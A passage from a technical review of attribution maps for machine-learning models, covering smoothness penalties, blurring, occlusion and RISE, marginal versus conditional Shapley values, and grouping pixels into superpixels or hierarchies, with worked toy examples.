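The advantage over the elastic net was larger for new people than within the same person. This is consistent with the argument for the penalty. The exact position of an active region differs between brains, which should affect a model that uses whole regions less than one that uses a few single voxels. Within the same person, the small advantage over the elastic net was not statistically significant, but the advantage over support vector regression was larger than for new people.

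Michel and colleagues also found that varying the strength of the penalty a thousandfold hardly changed the accuracy, although the weights gathered in fewer clusters as the penalty grew. Accuracy alone therefore could not determine how smooth the map should be. They call a map interpretable if its non-zero weights form connected clusters, as their hypothesis predicts, so the interpretability of their maps isn't independent evidence for the hypothesis. Total variation nevertheless became a leading penalty for brain images. *Social-sparsity brain decoders* (2016) describes it as the state of the art and offers a faster alternative with almost the same accuracy.

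Even here, the condition about neighbouring coefficients can fail. If one voxel is a suppressor for its neighbour, the best weights have opposite signs, as in the two-sensor example. The penalty would pull these weights towards each other and leave more of the noise in the prediction.

### Training networks to have smooth maps

In a linear model, the weights are the gradient map, so penalising the weights also penalises the map. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Erion and colleagues penalised the total variation of the attribution map during training. They computed the map with expected gradients, their variant of Integrated Gradients, which averages over baselines from the training data. The penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that differences between neighbouring scores follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, in which most differences are tiny but a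 few can be large. They divided each map by its standard deviation before applying the penalty, because the network could otherwise have reduced the penalty by making all the scores small.

They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they took a trained VGG-16 and continued its training with the penalty.

| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
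|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weaker penalty | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger penalty | 93% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 1 epoch | 70.9% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet, 1.25 epochs | 70.9% | 67.4% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training pictures. For the last quarter of an epoch on ImageNet, the penalty was twice as strong.)

The maps became visibly smoother and often followed the object's shape more closely. On ImageNet, this was also true of maps from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which the penalty didn't directly involve. The penalty had apparently changed the networks themselves, not only their scores under one method.

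The penalised networks were also more accurate on noisy images. When Erion and colleagues added strong random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the network with the stronger penalty was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. The same penalty on plain gradients did not produce this gain. With the weaker penalty, both versions gave only small improvements.

The argument about equally good models cannot justify the stronger penalty on CIFAR-10, because the fall in accuracy from 93% to 85% shows that the rougher network is measurably better. The weaker penalty fits the argument much better, but its benefits were modest. The range of useful penalties was narrow, since one ten times as strong as the stronger penalty destroyed the network's accuracy.

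The robustness results are real, but they don't show that smooth weights protect against every kind of change to the input. If independent noise with variance v affects each pixel, it adds v to the variance of model A's output, v/2 to B's and 2v to C's. B does best because it averages the noise over neighbouring pixels. But if brighter light raises both pixels by the same amount, the outputs of A and B rise by that amount too, while C's stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the pixels.

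Another way to build smoothness into a network is to blur its internal feature maps. Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a block, placed after the first layers, that blurs these maps and adds the result back to the originals. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5%, and accuracy with the block was 80.8%. On Imagenette, adversarial training alone reduced it from 96.3% to 70.8%, and adding the block reduced it further to 66.6%.

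The block's main benefit was stability. Adversarial training had made the maps change more relative to changes in the output, and the block reversed some of this. The ordinary networks still scored best on this measure for all three datasets and both attribution methods. Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity and stability but not total variation, so we can't conclude from their results that neighbouring scores became more alike.

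### Averaging as noise reduction

The third argument treats each score as a measurement with an error. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the scores s₁ = t₁ + e₁ and s₂ = t₂ + e₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the correct values and the errors are independent with variance σ². As an estimate of t₁, the score s₁ has a mean squared error of σ². For the average of the two scores, it is

(t₁ − t₂)²/4 + σ²/2

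Averaging a pixel's score with its neighbour's halves the error variance but mixes in the neighbour's correct value, which may differ. Averaging helps if the two correct values differ by less than about 1.4 times the typical error (√2 σ).

Whether a map contains such errors depends on what it is meant to describe. The speckle in a network's gradient is part of the exact derivative, so σ is practically zero and averaging can only make the scores less accurate. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels may reflect how the network's gradients truly behave. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from the method's limitations. Shapley values computed from a sample of the possible orders contain random errors, but sampling more orders would reduce them without averaging the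 scores of neighbouring pixels.

If the map is meant to describe what any network would learn from the data, differences between retrained networks are errors. Averaging neighbouring pixels can cancel these errors especially well. When two pixels are perfectly correlated, the data determine the sum of their weights, so the average weight is the same in every model that fits. This is probably why the maps in the ocean-temperature experiment by Krell and colleagues were much more accurate for blocks of four cells than for single cells.

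*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example of such errors from 50 models trained on features of artificial time series. A signal and its rolling average, which had a correlation of 0.996, swapped places in the importance ranking about half the time. The order of two such features is no more informative than a coin toss, so equal scores would be a better summary. But correlation doesn't always make the order arbitrary. On average, features from the same series swapped places 9% of the time, compared with 13 to 14% for features from different series.

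### Blurred Integrated Gradients

Rao, Böhle and Schiele provided the best-known evidence for averaging in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), where they blurred finished maps. They extended the tests to deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Like the tests of DAVE, these tests used mosaics of four photographs and measured how much of the positive score lay in the correct photograph.

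Without blurring, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did poorly, with positive scores nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. On VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, wider blurs gave steadily better results. With the widest blur, Integrated Gradients did better than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, which is easier. The two methods' results on individual mosaics also became more alike, with their rank correlation rising from 0.3 to 0.78.

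Rao and colleagues suggest an explanation. In a ReLU network, gradient times input is complete apart from constant terms, so the scores of all the pixels that feed into a unit add up to that unit's output. Positive and negative scores are closely mixed in the raw map, and a wide blur lets them cancel, leaving only the net contribution of each area. Positive scores then gather around the object.

Blurring did not systematically improve gradient times input for ResNets, or for a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the signals between layers. Rao and colleagues think recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves much of the information into the constant terms, which gradient times input leaves out.

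The widest blur filter was also wider than a single photograph. It covered 257 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 64, while the mosaics were 448 pixels wide and each photograph in them was 224. If the map had consisted of independent random numbers, this blur would have left only about four independent values in the whole map. Random values would not have favoured the correct photograph, so the good results show that the raw maps contained information about it. But the results concern the choice between four large areas, so they provide little evidence about the scores of individual pixels.

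### Edges, textures and small lesions

Averaging C's gradient, like filtering it, leaves a blank map. A model that ignored the picture entirely would have the same one.

Texture detectors have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a network responds to stripes that repeat every four pixels, so that its gradient alternates between positive and negative with the same period. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels removes more than 99% of this pattern, nearly erasing a correct map. The same blur makes a map of independent random numbers look orderly, because it raises the correlation between neighbouring scores from zero to 0.94, almost the same as for the pixels of a photograph.

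Contributions (weight times brightness) can remain after blurring even when the gradient averages out. If the picture contains the stripes that the network responds to, the positive weights fall on bright pixels and the negative weights on dark ones. With mid-grey as the zero baseline, every contribution is then positive, and neighbouring scores are similar even before blurring. In other pictures, the contributions may alternate as much as the gradient does.

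Blurring a map can also make a small lesion score lower than a larger but less important area. Suppose a correct map gives a score of 1 to a lesion of 3 by 3 pixels and 0.05 to a broad area of tissue elsewhere in the scan. After a blur with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, the lesion's highest score is only about 0.02, while the middle of the broad area still scores 0.05. A doctor who starts with the highest score would then look in the wrong place first.

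Averaging moves credit across an object's boundary to pixels that may have no effect. Rao and colleagues showed this with a second version of their test, in which each photograph passed through the network separately and could not influence the classes of the others. The unblurred gradient-based maps were almost perfect. Blurring made them slightly worse because some of the score leaked into neighbouring photographs, where the correct score was zero.

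### Limiting the damage

Defenders of smoothness can answer the objection about boundaries by using a penalty or filter that preserves edges, such as total variation. Total variation is 1 for both a sudden jump from 0 to 1 and a gradual rise in ten equal steps. The sum of squared differences is 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the gradual rise, so penalising it encourages blurred boundaries. Total variation avoids this problem, which is why engineers were already using it to remove noise from images before Michel and colleagues applied it to brain scans.

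The total variation penalty is still larger per pixel for small regions than for large ones. A square of k by k pixels with a score of 1 on a background of zero has a total variation of 4k, or 4/k per pixel, which is 1.33 for a square 3 pixels wide and 0.13 for one 30 pixels wide. In striped textures, every change between positive and negative scores adds to the penalty, so an edge-preserving method keeps the outline of an object better than its texture.

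Averaging within superpixels also follows visible edges. Pan and Jiang (2016), in *A Deep Learning Based Fast Image Saliency Detection Algorithm*, repeatedly changed a picture until a network no longer recognised the object, and used the difference between the original and changed pictures as a raw map. They then divided the original into about 100 superpixels and gave every pixel the average score of its superpixel. This filled holes, sharpened outlines and removed isolated specks. It hardly mattered whether the network had used every pixel inside the outline, since they wanted to find objects. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) presents this kind of averaging as a compromise between discontinuous pixel maps and the coarse maps of masking methods.

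Using the method to explain a network also requires assuming that all the pixels in a superpixel affect the output equally. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) defends this assumption by arguing that these pixels usually belong to the same object. Superpixels made the maps of networks trained on separate data more alike. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the shared scores are correct, since two blank maps would be identical. The assumption can fail too, because an edge detector gives opposite weights to pixels that may lie in the same superpixel.

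Erion and colleagues object instead that smoothing a finished map may misrepresent the network, and they prefer to put the prior on the network during training. The resulting map needs no filtering and accurately describes the network that produced it. This is reasonable for someone who can still choose a model, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to explain a network already in use.

The simplest solution is to state the resolution of the map. If the scores are complete, their sum over a block of pixels can be reported as the block's contribution. For the pair (1, 0.8), C's contributions of 1 and −0.8 add up to 0.2, which is its output. The gradient can also be summed over a block, which gives the effect of brightening the whole block. The calculation is nearly the same as blurring, but the reader knows that the scores apply to blocks rather than individual pixels.

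### Where smoothness is required

Association maps must be smooth to the extent that the inputs are correlated. The bound also holds exactly for correlations calculated from a finite sample, if ρ is calculated from the same sample. If two scores in a correlation map differ by more than √(2(1 − ρ)), the program has a mistake.

Neighbouring pixels need not receive similar scores when the scores measure sensitivity. The gradients of models B and C are both correct, although only B's is smooth. Smoothing a network's gradient is wrong if the reader will take the result to describe individual pixels. It can be right if the aim is to estimate what many equally good networks have in common, or how a network responds when whole areas change together.

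Neighbouring pixels need not have similar contribution scores, because the similarity depends on the baseline and the size of the units. C's two pixels have scores of opposite sign with a baseline of zero but equal scores with a blurred baseline, so readers of a contribution map need to know its baseline.

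## Removing an input its neighbours reveal

Removal methods measure how much part of an input contributes by removing it and running the model again. The removed part has to be replaced with something, and when inputs are correlated, the choice of replacement can determine the resulting map. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) show that three choices define any removal method: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove inputs, and how to combine the results of different removals.

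### Occlusion and RISE

The oldest of these methods for image networks is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture in steps and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a region R is the drop in output:

f(x) − f(x with R covered)

In one picture, covering a Pomeranian's face with a square made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply. When the square covered the face but not a nearby ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The result also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

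RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darkens many parts of the picture at once:

1. Draw a coarse grid and keep each cell with probability p, setting the others to zero.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture by interpolation and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the picture by this mask and run the network.
4. Repeat with N masks and average the masks, weighting each one by the class probability it produced.

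In symbols, with M_k,i for the value of mask k at pixel i,

scoreᵢ = (1 / (N · E[Mᵢ])) · Σ f(x · M_k) · M_k,i

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that if the masks contained only zeros and ones, this would be the average output when pixel i is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to find out why a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

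For model A, which returns x₁, suppose the picture is (1, 1) and each pixel is visible half the time. The average output is 1 when x₁ is visible and 0.5 when x₂ is visible. The unused pixel x₂ therefore scores 0.5, the average output over all masks, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative. The coarse masks also make the map smooth regardless of what the network computes. Petsiuk and colleagues chose them because masking pixels independently would require far more samples, and because small scattered changes can affect the output erratically.

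### Colours, blurs and random draws

Removing x₁ from the pair (1, 1) is the easiest way to compare replacements. The table shows how far the average output then falls for model A (x₁), model B (the average of the pixels) and model C (x₁ − x₂). Marginal draws take x₁ from the data regardless of x₂, while conditional draws take it from pairs in which x₂ is 1.

| Replacement for x₁ | Average new value | Drop for A | Drop for B | Drop for C |
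|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A brighter colour | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Full blur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal draws | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional draws | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

A fixed colour is easy to use, but choosing a brighter one reverses the sign of every score here. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that an average-coloured baseline gives too little credit to regions that look average. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixel values.

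The replacement can also add new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp outline, but a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. They therefore used a blurred background when testing maps by adding pixels, and a constant colour when deleting them.

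Marginal draws use real pixel values but often combine them in ways that are rare in real images. With x₂ fixed at 1, about 55% of the draws for x₁ produce a pair whose difference is more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with about 0.3% of real pairs.

### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Prediction difference analysis uses conditional draws for photographs. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels and looked at a slightly larger patch, 14 by 14, around each one. They assumed that the pixels in the larger patch follow a multivariate normal distribution, which allowed them to draw ten plausible fillings for the gap given its border. They ran the network on each filling and averaged the class probability. The score is the weight of evidence,

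log₂ odds(with the patch) − log₂ odds(without it)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5 and the patch scores about 2.6. Because the patches overlap, each pixel receives the average score of all the patches that contain it.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also filled the gaps with patches from the same position in other photographs. These marginal draws gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, such as those around a saxophone. With conditional draws, the scores were more concentrated on the object. This is expected, because a patch then scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its border.

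The method is slow, however, and took 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) also objects that a normal distribution fitted to small patches ignores the rest of the scene, which matters because the same border can surround different things in different scenes.

Inpainting networks, which learn to fill holes in pictures, can take the whole scene into account. Chang et al. and Agarwal et al. both introduced them to image attribution in 2019. The procedure is otherwise the same: hide a region, fill it, run the classifier and record the change in its output. Diffusion models, now the usual image generators, can produce many different fillings for one hole.

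To draw correctly from the conditional distribution, a generator must produce each possible filling as often as it would appear in real pictures, as well as making the fillings convincing. Suppose a hidden region contains a ball in half of all pictures with the same surroundings, and the classifier's probability for "ball" is 0.9 with the ball and 0.1 without it. The average after removal should be 0.5, a drop of 0.4 from 0.9. A generator that always paints grass would make the drop 0.8, even if all its pictures looked perfect.

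### Shapley values under both kinds of removal

The Shapley value combines removals in every possible order. Two pixels have only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

Here v(S) is the average output when the pixels in S keep their values and random draws replace the rest. Let the pixels be Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.95, and let the picture again be (1, 1). Whatever the kind of removal, the average output with no pixels present is 0 for both A and C, and with both pixels present A returns 1 and C returns 0.

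The difference comes from the values for a single pixel. Under marginal removal, the missing pixel averages 0, so v({1}) and v({2}) are 1 and 0 for A, and 1 and −1 for C. Under conditional removal, the missing pixel averages 0.95 because its neighbour is 1, so v({1}) and v({2}) are 1 and 0.95 for A, and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 for C.

| Model and removal | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
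| A, conditional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.525 | ½(0.95 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.475 |
| C, marginal | ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 + 1) = 1 | ½(−1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −1 |
| C, conditional | ½(0.05 − 0) + ½(0 + 0.05) = 0.05 | ½(−0.05 − 0) + ½(0 − 0.05) = −0.05 |

Model B scores (0.5, 0.5) either way, so conditional removal makes the maps of A and B almost as similar as their outputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with two such inputs:

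φ₁ = w₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal score. The second is the amount that conditional removal moves from one pixel to the other.

Subtracting the two Shapley formulas gives φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}). Under conditional removal, v({1}) and v({2}) are the best guesses of the output from each pixel alone. Two highly correlated pixels of similar brightness usually lead to similar guesses, so conditional Shapley values tend to be smooth for the same reason as association maps. For the pair (1, 0.8), C's conditional scores are 0.145 and 0.055, both positive even though its weights have opposite signs.

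These maps can still assign a nonzero value to an input that is uninformative on its own, so they are not association maps. In the two-sensor example, the suppressor d is such an input. If s and d have mean zero and equal variance, the best guess of s from the first sensor is (s + d)/2, and adding the second sensor corrects it to s. The suppressor's Shapley value is half of that correction, (s − d)/4.

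### Which removal is right?

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional removal. They want v(S) to resemble the model's output when somebody knows only the features in S, and the conditional expectation is the estimate of that output with the smallest mean squared error. Kernel SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, approximates this expectation with marginal draws. Aas and colleagues warn that the results can be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model.

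*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal average, which had been used as an approximation to the conditional average, is the correct quantity. The paper distinguishes a property of the world from the number entered into the model to represent it. Setting the number for x₁ by hand doesn't change the number for x₂, however closely the underlying properties are related, so the average output after such an intervention is exactly the marginal average. In the paper's first example, two binary features are always equal and the model returns the first. When both are 1, conditional removal gives each a score of ¼, although the second has no effect on the output.

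In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also object to scores for features that the model never uses. By a well-known theorem, the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this doesn't single out one map, because the Shapley value can be applied to a model in many ways, with very different results. Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with the values of one reference input.

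Some experiments in this dispute assume what they are supposed to test. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and counted any departure from wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as an error, but that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the conditional Shapley values. Each side's preferred method was therefore bound to do well if its values were estimated accurately.

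Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer better evidence for conditional removal. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 features, each a noisy reading of that example's hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give its five highest scores to those five features. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal combined readings of 0 and 1 from different examples, which created new outliers during the calculation.

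This is a favourable case for conditional removal, since the detector's only task is to detect broken correlations. But marginal scores are also fragile in ordinary models. The model with weights (100, −99) gives the same output as model A when the pixels are perfectly correlated. For the input (1, 1), its marginal scores are 100 and −99, while its conditional scores are both 0.5, the same as A's.

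Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to hide its dependence on sex. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores stayed similar, which an auditor would want to know. The conditional score alone doesn't prove discrimination, though, because a feature can receive credit merely because it is correlated with one the model uses. Chen and colleagues, who recommend choosing between marginal and conditional scores according to purpose, trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received a substantial conditional score, although the model didn't use it.

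Rozenfeld objects that conditional removal treats correlation as causation. Causal Shapley values for model A would be (1, 0) if x₁ caused x₂, and (0.05, 0.95) if x₂ caused x₁. The conditional scores, (0.525, 0.475), are the average of the two. Neither pixel in a photograph causes the other, so these scores would be seriously wrong if they were meant as causal effects. The objection is weaker against Aas and colleagues, who want to describe what somebody can infer from a pixel.

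I think the causal argument is enough to justify marginal scores for an engineer who wants to know what the program does with each number. But it doesn't make them a reliable account of how the program treats real pictures, because they may depend on outputs that no real picture could produce.

### The cost of a data model

Conditional removal also requires a model of the data, and errors in that model affect the map. If someone estimated the correlation between the two pixels as 0.8 instead of 0.95, model A's scores would change from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.6, 0.4), even though the classifier and the picture were the same.

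The obvious estimate, averaging the outputs for examples that match the visible features, soon fails because too few examples match. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, whose exact height probably nobody else in the dataset shares. For photographs, matching thousands of pixels is impractical. Other approaches weight similar examples more heavily or assume a Gaussian distribution, as Aas and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did. Frye and colleagues developed two methods for more complex data. One is a generative model that fills in the missing features. The other is a surrogate, a second network that learns to reproduce the original network's output from inputs with random parts hidden.

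Chen, Covert and colleagues consider the surrogate and the generative model the most promising approaches. The surrogate needs only one run for each set of visible features, and it was more accurate in experiments by Frye and colleagues. But other researchers can reuse a generative model for any classifier of the same data. Both are hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial examples and the number of possible sets of visible features grows exponentially with the number of features.

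### Causal and manifold-restricted compromises

Several researchers have tried to avoid the choice by adding causal knowledge. Causal Shapley values, by Heskes and colleagues, use a diagram of which features affect which others. Asymmetric Shapley values, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, give more weight to feature orders in which causes come before effects. Shapley Flow, by Wang and colleagues, scores the arrows in the diagram instead of the features. These methods can separate direct from indirect effects, but someone has to supply the diagram. That may be possible for blood pressure and age, but it is hard to see what one would draw for neighbouring pixels, whose common cause is a surface or a light outside the picture.

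*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2022) replaces missing features with a baseline, but multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the resulting input. With a baseline of zeros, removing x₂ from (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), which has about 1% of the density of (1, 1), so the model's behaviour there hardly affects the scores. However, the scores then add up to a change in the product of output and density, which is harder to interpret than a change in output.

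### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Some limitations remain even with a better replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, any complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. A method is linear if the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

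A variant of model A shows the difficulty:

f(x) = x₁ − ½ sin(2πx₁)

At (1, 1) the sine is zero, and its average over the data is also zero, so the marginal Shapley values are (1, 0), exactly as for A. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores. But raising x₁ from 1 to 1.05 raises A's output to 1.05 and lowers this model's output to about 0.90. Because both models get the same scores, the map doesn't show which way the output would move. The scores correctly describe the contribution relative to the baseline, but a user who wants to know the effect of a small change should make that change and run the model.

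Sarpong and Commey regard the theorem as a reason why attribution methods must disagree. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. That seems too strict if the user states how inputs are removed, because v(S) then has a definite meaning. For models with several outputs, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, proved that Shapley's axioms require separate scores for each output, so a joint map for all the classes would violate at least one axiom.

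### Redundant pixels

Conditional removal of x₁ lowers model A's average output by only 0.05, even though x₁ is the only input A uses, because x₂ reveals almost all of what x₁ contained. Real pixels may be even easier to restore because they have many neighbours. A map made by removing one pixel at a time can therefore be nearly blank over the region the prediction depends on.

Suppose a region contains 100 perfectly correlated pixels, and the output would fall by 1 if all of them were removed. Under conditional removal, removing just one changes nothing, so each scores zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over all the orders in which the pixels could be added. The first pixel added reveals the rest and gets the full credit. Each pixel comes first in 1% of the orders, so each scores 0.01 and the total is 1. Scores this small are hard to estimate, because with 1,000 random orders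 the typical error would be about 0.003, nearly a third of the score.

The model itself can also make inputs redundant. When both inputs to the earlier unit max(0, 1 − a − b) are 1, resetting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 0. Occluding one input at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, as gradient times input did.

Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing one pixel to have no effect on an image network's output, but they measured one. Averages may hide how much a single replacement matters. For model C, conditional draws of x₁ change the average output by only 0.05, but individual outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.31, about as much as C's output varies across all real pictures. An image network that responds strongly to fine detail could behave similarly, especially if the draws get that detail slightly wrong. Their single-pixel maps were hard to interpret, and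 larger patches gave clearer maps until the patches were so large that the maps blurred.

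## Pixels, regions and scales as units of attribution

Enlarging a photograph can lower every score in its attribution map. Conditional Shapley values split credit equally among identical pixels, and doubling a picture's width and height turns each pixel into four near-copies. Each score falls to about a quarter, while the total for any region stays the same. Most programs rescale the map's colours, so a viewer wouldn't notice the change, but a fixed threshold for "important" pixels would stop working.

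The totals stay the same only if the whole picture is enlarged equally. Suppose the picture is (1, 1), but x₁ appears four times and x₂ once. For model A, which returns x₁, the conditional scores were 0.525 and 0.475 before the copying. With four copies, at least one copy of x₁ comes before x₂ in four-fifths of the orders, so the copies together receive 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 and x₂ receives 0.19. Credit shifts from x₂ to x₁ even though the copies add no information. A large uniform area of a photograph may gain credit in the same way.

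Treating the four copies as one unit restores the score of 0.525. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) recommends scoring whole sets of features because splitting importance among near-duplicates can hide it. Larger units also require less computation, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, because g groups leave only 2^g combinations to consider instead of 2^d.

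### Inputs that act only together

Single-pixel scores also cannot capture interactions between pixels, even when the pixels are uncorrelated. Let f(x) = x₁x₂, with both pixels equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Removing either pixel lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Predicting all three results by adding pixel scores would require φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which is impossible. We can predict all three by giving the pair a single score of 1 and subtracting it once if either or both pixels are removed.

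You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure this failure with the deletion error, which for a set S of removed inputs is

|f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ φᵢ|, summed over the inputs i in S

The smallest possible total error over all sets, calculated for products of 2 to 20 inputs, fits a curve that grows by a factor of about 1.94 with each extra input. This growth is conjectured to continue for larger products. But the number of sets doubles with each input, so the average error per set falls slowly. For 20 inputs it is about 0.18, which is still substantial for an output of 1.

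You and colleagues also proved that groups can reduce the error to zero for any polynomial, with at most one group per term. But the groups have to match the terms, and nobody knows the terms of a trained image network. They therefore build a new model around the original network. It learns groups of features, runs the network on each group separately and adds up the weighted results. The group scores are exact for the new model, but not for the original network.

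### Superpixels and grids

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), first divides a picture into superpixels, then fits a linear model with one coefficient per superpixel. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial, because LIME can only test the regions it starts with. The default algorithm, Quick-Shift, groups similar pixels regardless of what the picture shows.

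Such a segmentation can go wrong when something partly covers an object or the image is noisy. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), noise can make superpixels very unequal in size and so change which areas LIME marks as relevant. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the superpixels by hand.

A regular grid doesn't depend on the picture's content, but it cuts across objects. Square blocks still brought the maps closer to the truth in the ocean-temperature experiment. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that RISE gave accurate but coarse maps when the grid had fewer than about 6 cells along each side. With more than 12, the maps were noisy unless RISE used over 10,000 masks. Replacing the squares with irregular polygons modestly improved insertion and deletion scores.

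### Hierarchical games

The Owen value, proposed by Guillermo Owen in 1977, is a Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If the four copies of x₁ form a group, all four come before x₂ in half of these orders and after it in the other half. The group therefore scores 0.525, the same as x₁ before it was copied, and each copy scores 0.131.

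A pixel whose neighbours make it redundant gets a low Shapley value because it shares the credit with many others. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that this low value is wrong and give it as another reason for using groups. They attribute it to Shapley's axiom that an input gets zero if it never affects the output, but that axiom applies only if the pixel has no effect in any combination, including those in which its neighbours are missing.

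For images, programs usually arrange the groups in a tree. They split the picture into two regions, split each of those in two, and so on. Let Q be the set of pixels already present and T a region that contains pixel i. If T splits into T₁, which contains i, and T₂, the score is

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

and if T isn't split any further, it is

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|

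The first formula averages over the absence and presence of the neighbouring region. The second divides a region's credit equally among its |T| pixels. The number of model runs grows as 4^d with the depth d of the tree, so programs cap the number of runs and split the highest-scoring regions first.

The SHAP software cuts the picture into ever smaller rectangles. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the picture instead. Starting with single pixels, their program repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions whose union has the smallest value of

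(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

This tree generally gave better results than rectangles and needed fewer model runs to find the object in seven experiments with image classifiers, an object detector and other models.

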